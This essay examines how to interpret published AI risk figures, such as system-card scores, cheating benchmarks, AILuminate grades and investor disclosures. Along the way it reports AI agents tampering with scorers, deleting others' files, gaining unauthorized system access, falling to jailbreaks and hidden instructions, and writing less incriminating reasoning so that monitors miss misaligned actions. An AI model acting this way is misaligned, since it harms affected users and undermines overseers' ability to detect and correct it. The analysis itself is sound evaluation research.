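Developers, testing companies and regulators already publish or demand figures on AI risk. Readers can judge these figures by asking what they count, what population the sample represents, and how the analyst combined the scores. They can also ask whether anyone corrected for the classifier's errors, whether the margin of error allows for cases that resemble each other, and whether anyone claims that AI caused an outcome.

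The table applies these questions to seven sources. The usage studies by OpenAI and Anthropic score real conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), part of the safety documentation published with the model, reports scores on test cases. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* ranks models on safety tests, and MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades them with the AILuminate benchmark. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares AI incidents with what companies had told investors. Meta's figures on harmful Facebook posts, published since 2018, come from an older practice.

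| Source | Unit | What the sample represents | Classifier error | Dependence | Rule of combination | Causal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage figures | Users and messages | A week of ChatGPT use | No published correction | No interval | Share flagged | Only that an update improved replies |
| Anthropic's usage study | Conversations | A week of consumer Claude use | Not corrected | Interval treats conversations as independent | Share at each severity grade | None about life outside the chat |
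| OpenAI's addendum | Replies | Deliberately hard cases | Not corrected | No interval | Share of acceptable replies | Only that an update improved replies |
| Gray Swan's cheating test | Runs by an AI agent | 25 test scenarios | Not stated beside the scores | Runs grouped by scenario | Average of the 25 scenarios | None |
| AILuminate | Replies | Prompts written for the test | Partly cancels, because the same judge scores a reference system | Not part of the grade | Share of bad replies, cut into five grades | None |
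| Allmendinger and colleagues | Incidents | Reported incidents at companies that file with US regulators | A person checked a sample of labels | Also compared incidents within the same companies | Share with a matching disclosure | A suggested reason why companies disclose |
| Meta's prevalence figures | Views of posts | Ordinary Facebook use | People label the sample | Published as a range | Share of views | None |

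Only Meta's headline figure comes from people labelling a sample of ordinary use. The two AI usage studies also sample ordinary use but rely on a classifier to label it. The test scores come from situations that somebody chose or wrote.

### System-card scores on hard cases

OpenAI warns that the error rates on the mental health and emotional reliance tests in its addendum don't apply to ordinary traffic, because it built the tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well.

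Choosing cases this way can also make a newer model look better than it is. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. On a test set of only the requests that the older model failed, the older model would score 0% and the newer one 90%, although they are equally safe. This may be one reason OpenAI's automated test showed a larger improvement than live traffic did.

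Small changes in scores are hard to interpret because the addendum gives neither confidence intervals nor the number of test cases. For example, the extremism score fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. To distinguish a decline of that size from chance, OpenAI would need about 7,800 independent prompts for each model, or fewer if both models answered the same prompts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeats the warning about hard cases but adds 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Older models refused fewer of these prompts, which OpenAI says is expected because the attacks were designed to defeat those models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Those prompts test whether Astra's refusals generalize beyond the attacks it trained on, but they don't make the comparison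 with older models fair.

Some results in the card depend heavily on how individual attempts are combined. Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in web pages or files could redirect the model. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attack succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against Astra, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, 8.5% would correspond to a success rate of 0.6% per attempt. If attacks always succeeded in a few scenarios and never in the rest, the rate per attempt would also be 8.5%. The 15-attempt figure is appropriate for assessing a persistent attacker, but a company needs the per-attempt rate to estimate how many attacks will succeed.

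The unit matters just as much in the card's simulated mental health conversations, where the score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. If 99% of messages complied and every conversation had 20 of them, 1% of conversations would contain a violation if the violations were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, and 20% would if each violation were in a different conversation.

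The card also includes a comparison closer to what users experience, in which OpenAI placed models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and counted unintended outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases. Without a written policy on when to ask for confirmation, Sol caused such outcomes in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%, a ratio of 5.5. With the policy, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, a ratio of 2.7. The rates with the policy are the better guide to what changes for users, although the tasks are still deliberately difficult.

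### Ordinary work, intervals and severe incidents

OpenAI also simulated how Astra would behave on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. On a matched set of tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misaligned behaviour than Sol. OpenAI describes the overall prevalence as very low, but cautions that the results are more useful for judging risk inside the company than for measuring safety elsewhere, because outside users do different work.

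The strength of this result depends on the number of flags. The 95% interval for the reduction would be about 43% to 62% if flags fell from 300 to 141, but 12% to 75% if they fell from 30 to 14.

The judge may also have caught a smaller share of Astra's misaligned actions than of Sol's. It looked for misalignment in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the judge caught 80% of Sol's misaligned actions but only 60% of Astra's, a 53% fall in flags would correspond to a 37% fall in misaligned actions.

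Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) gave rates of harmless replies with margins of error, but the requests were written to test the model. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) presented automated safety results as changes from an earlier model, which show whether results improved or worsened but not the underlying rates. None of these figures is a rate for ordinary traffic with a margin of error. Anthropic's usage study gives such rates, though its margins of error leave out classifier error.

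Some launch decisions don't depend on a rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, separates tests for "High" biological capability from tests for "Critical" capability. Whether a model can do something dangerous at all is a reasonable basis for requiring safeguards, but it doesn't show how many people will try to misuse the model.

For severe failures, searching every record can be more useful than estimating a rate from a sample. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. That scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review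 the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four cases and no others as severe.

Finding all four known cases is encouraging but weak evidence that the search would find unknown ones. A search that catches 47% of cases would find four out of four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). The evidence is weaker still if the search's designers had the known cases in mind. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a useful rate, because 98% of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, and Claude could hardly have broken into anything in them.

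### What a league table can support

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and security, launched its tracker in December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Across 20 models, cheating ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the benchmark's 25 scenarios come from 11 environments and that each variant runs five times.

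Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. About 140 independent runs would give an interval of that width. If the other scores are based on similar amounts of information, Gemini 3.8 Flash is clearly worse than Opus 5.5, but the order near the top is less certain. The gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra would be 3.3 percentage points, give or take 3.6, and the gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0% of runs, would be 3.9 points, give or take 5.6. Because every model faces the same scenarios, comparing them scenario by scenario might narrow these margins.

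A buyer whose work resembles the tests can use the large gaps between models to choose one. But the average weights every scenario equally, and few companies divide their work that evenly. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so a company could weight them by its own mix of tasks.

The average also gives a trivial shortcut the same weight as a destructive one. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. A company with good backups might barely notice, while another could lose a week's work.

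Ranking models by cheating rate also does not rank them by the total harm they cause. If people gave the model with a 0.8% rate 100 million tasks and the one with a 62.8% rate 1 million, and the rates carried over to real use, the first would cheat 800,000 times and the second 628,000 times.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the inference that such a model is also a concern where the stakes are higher. Anthropic research cited by Faisal gives this some support, since models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. But that research concerns how learning to cheat affects a model. To show that the tracker predicts serious failures, researchers would have to compare models' scores with their behaviour in high-stakes settings. Until then, they have good reason to investigate a model with a high score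 but little reason to skip other tests on a model with a low one.

The ranking of models also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in other content, according to Faisal, but they cheated more than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An overall safety ranking would have to weight the hazards, and a company whose agents read emails from strangers would weight them differently from one whose agents work on its own code.

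Results from Gray Swan's red-teaming competitions differ sharply depending on whether success is measured per message or per person. In one competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 157,308 of the messages, or 2.8%, broke a model's safeguards. Only 1,179 participants, or 26%, ever succeeded, averaging 133 breaks each. If every message had had the same independent 2.8% chance, anyone who sent the average of about 1,260 messages would almost certainly have succeeded. Success must therefore have been concentrated among certain people, certain targets or both. A developer that used the 2.8% to predict an ordinary user's success rate would overestimate it for most people and greatly underestimate it for a few.

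Claims that every model cheats need similar care. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 in cybersecurity tests. That rate is substantial, but "every model cheated" would also be true of much safer models if the tests were long enough. A model that cheats once in 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of cheating at least once in 5,000. The 14.1% also isn't directly comparable with the figures in Gray Swan's table, because the tasks and rules differ.

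NIST states the limits of its figures on cheating by agents more explicitly. People confirmed each reported case of successful cheating, which removes most false positives, but NIST's software could still have missed cases. NIST therefore asks readers to treat the figures as detections by its current tool, not as an absolute claim about any model. Read this way, each figure is a lower bound on successful cheating in the runs examined.

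### AILuminate's grades

Rismani and colleagues found that many measures of ethical qualities lack guidance on what score should prompt a change. AILuminate does set thresholds. MLCommons launched version 1.0 in December 2024 with 12,000 hidden prompts covering 12 hazards, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. A system earns one of five grades according to its share of violating replies. For "Excellent", the share must be below 0.1%. The other grades depend on a reference system based on openly available models:

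| Grade | Violating replies compared with the reference |
|---|---|
| Very Good | Less than half as many |
| Good | Half to 1.5 times as many |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times as many |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many |

Suppose the reference violates the rules in 2% of replies. A system at 1.1% and another at 2.9% would both be "Good", while one at 0.9% would be "Very Good". Two systems with the same grade can therefore differ more than two with different grades. If MLCommons later adopted a safer reference with a rate of 1%, the system at 2.9% would drop to "Fair" without having changed.

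Comparing a system with a reference reduces the effect of an overly strict judge, because the judge is too strict about both. The threshold for "Excellent" is fixed at 0.1%, so it does not offset the judge's errors in this way. On 12,000 prompts, the threshold equals 12 replies, and a judge with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag about 12 replies from a perfect system. Even with a perfect judge, 12 violations would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.17% for the violation rate.

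A grade is still useful to a buyer who has to compare many systems and can't run 12,000 prompts, because it is evidence that one system broke the benchmark's rules less often than another on the same prompts. The buyer can't use it to forecast how a customer-service chatbot will behave when its users mostly ask about parcels.

### What the EU code asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for risk reporting that is much closer to a societal estimate. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Act's underlying duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable, the Commission can enforce them from August 2026.

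The safety chapter covers the most capable models and names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm from each risk, using evidence such as model tests, analyses of how harm could occur and monitoring after release. The estimate may be a number, a range or a verbal rating such as "moderate".

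Letting developers describe risk in words is sensible when data are scarce, since an invented percentage would give false precision. But verbal ratings are hard to compare or combine. Suppose ten developers each call a catastrophe "unlikely", and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1% if they all mean 1 in 1,000, but about 40% if they all mean 1 in 20. The Commission could reduce this problem without demanding exact forecasts by asking developers what range of probabilities each word covers.

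Outsiders may also see little of the reasoning. Signatories send full reports to the EU's AI Office but need to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

### What companies tell investors

US securities law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to publicly disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well this works for AI. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and used Claude models to sort both into 24 types of risk.

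For 1,901 incidents, company filings were available from before and after the event. In 50% of these cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In 44.5%, it disclosed the risk both times. Companies reported the incident itself in 1.7% of cases.

Coverage depended greatly on who suffered the harm. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as crashes involving driver-assistance software, but for only 2% of "social system harms", such as disinformation or damage to the news media. To check whether chance could explain this difference, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. By chance, 29% of the social harms would have matched an earlier disclosure, compared with the 1% that actually did.

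Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm in their filings mainly when it could cost them money. A person who suffers discrimination can sue, for example, while no particular person can sue over less trustworthy news. This explanation fits the pattern of disclosures, but the researchers did not observe costs. If they are right, adding up what companies disclose would systematically leave out the most widely shared harms.

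The 50% does not measure the share of AI risk that companies hide. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents, and the databases depend on news coverage. Privately held companies are missing, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. On the other hand, the test was lenient. Almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. An investor can learn from such a sentence that a type of failure is possible, but not how often it happens or how many people it affects.

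The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. A change in the mix of incidents can't explain the whole drop, because coverage also improved within categories. The undisclosed share of system failures fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. For social system harms, it fell only from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

### Prevalence on social media

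Social media companies have measured harmful content on their platforms for longer. Meta defines prevalence as

estimated views of violating content / estimated views of all content.

When harm is measured by views, a threatening post that a million people see counts a million times as much as one that a single person sees. Counting views measures exposure better than counting posts. AI companies have no exact equivalent, because usually only one person sees a chatbot's reply. However, they could weight a fault in a public chatbot such as Grok by how many people saw the result.

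Meta samples views and has people label the content. For rare violations, it samples more heavily where it expects to find them, and for some of the rarest it publishes only an upper limit. In the third quarter of 2020, it estimated that hate speech made up 0.10% to 0.11% of views on Facebook. With a simple random sample, a 95% interval that narrow would require about 1.6 million labels. YouTube publishes a similar figure for all violating videos, which was 0.16% to 0.18% of views in late 2020.

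Meta also hired the accounting firm EY to audit its figures. In 2022 EY concluded that Meta had calculated them fairly by its own stated criteria and that its internal controls worked. An audit like this can catch miscounting, but it doesn't test whether the criteria are sound. When Meta relaxed its rules on hateful content in January 2025, some posts stopped counting as violations, so prevalence could fall even if users kept seeing the same posts.

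A company can also publish a correct figure that doesn't show how much harm it missed. Facebook used to emphasize that, of the hate speech it removed, its software found about 97% before any user reported it. In 2021, former employee Frances Haugen disclosed internal estimates that the company acted on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech. Both figures could be right, because the first is a share of the hate speech Facebook removed and the second is a share of all hate speech. Similarly, an AI company that reported only how many dangerous conversations its safeguards had blocked would leave out the ones they missed.

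AI developers have begun to allow outside reviews, though on narrower terms than a financial audit. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of an August 2026 report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they had only Anthropic's internal report to examine. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. Reviewers with this level of access can find a gap in an argument, but they would need the transcripts, or a sample of them, to find a miscount. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future reviews.

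### The case for publishing imperfect figures

Companies that publish rough figures can reasonably argue that the alternative is usually to publish nothing. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves, which supports this argument. A company that reports a million users in distress gets alarming headlines that a rival can avoid by measuring nothing. If critics treat every imperfect figure as a scandal, other companies will learn not to publish theirs.

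Rough figures can also be good enough to act on. Even if OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning were three times too high, about 400,000 people a week would still have needed a good reply.

This defence is weaker when a company omits information it could easily publish. It could report the number of test cases behind a score, or a judge's error rate on conversations that people agreed to share, without revealing anything about individual users. Caveats can't replace these numbers. Readers can't tell from a warning that figures may change significantly whether the true rate might be 10% or 90% lower, and news reports often omit the warning.

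Privacy is a stronger reason for leaving some questions unanswered. To count how many different people show signs of suicidal planning over a year, OpenAI would have to keep a record of who they were. Hackers could steal that record, and a court could order the company to hand it over. But OpenAI could limit the record to a random sample of accounts. In October 2025, a 0.1% sample would have covered about 800,000 weekly users, with roughly 1,200 of them flagged in any week. That would be enough to estimate how often the same people reappear, and OpenAI could then delete the records.
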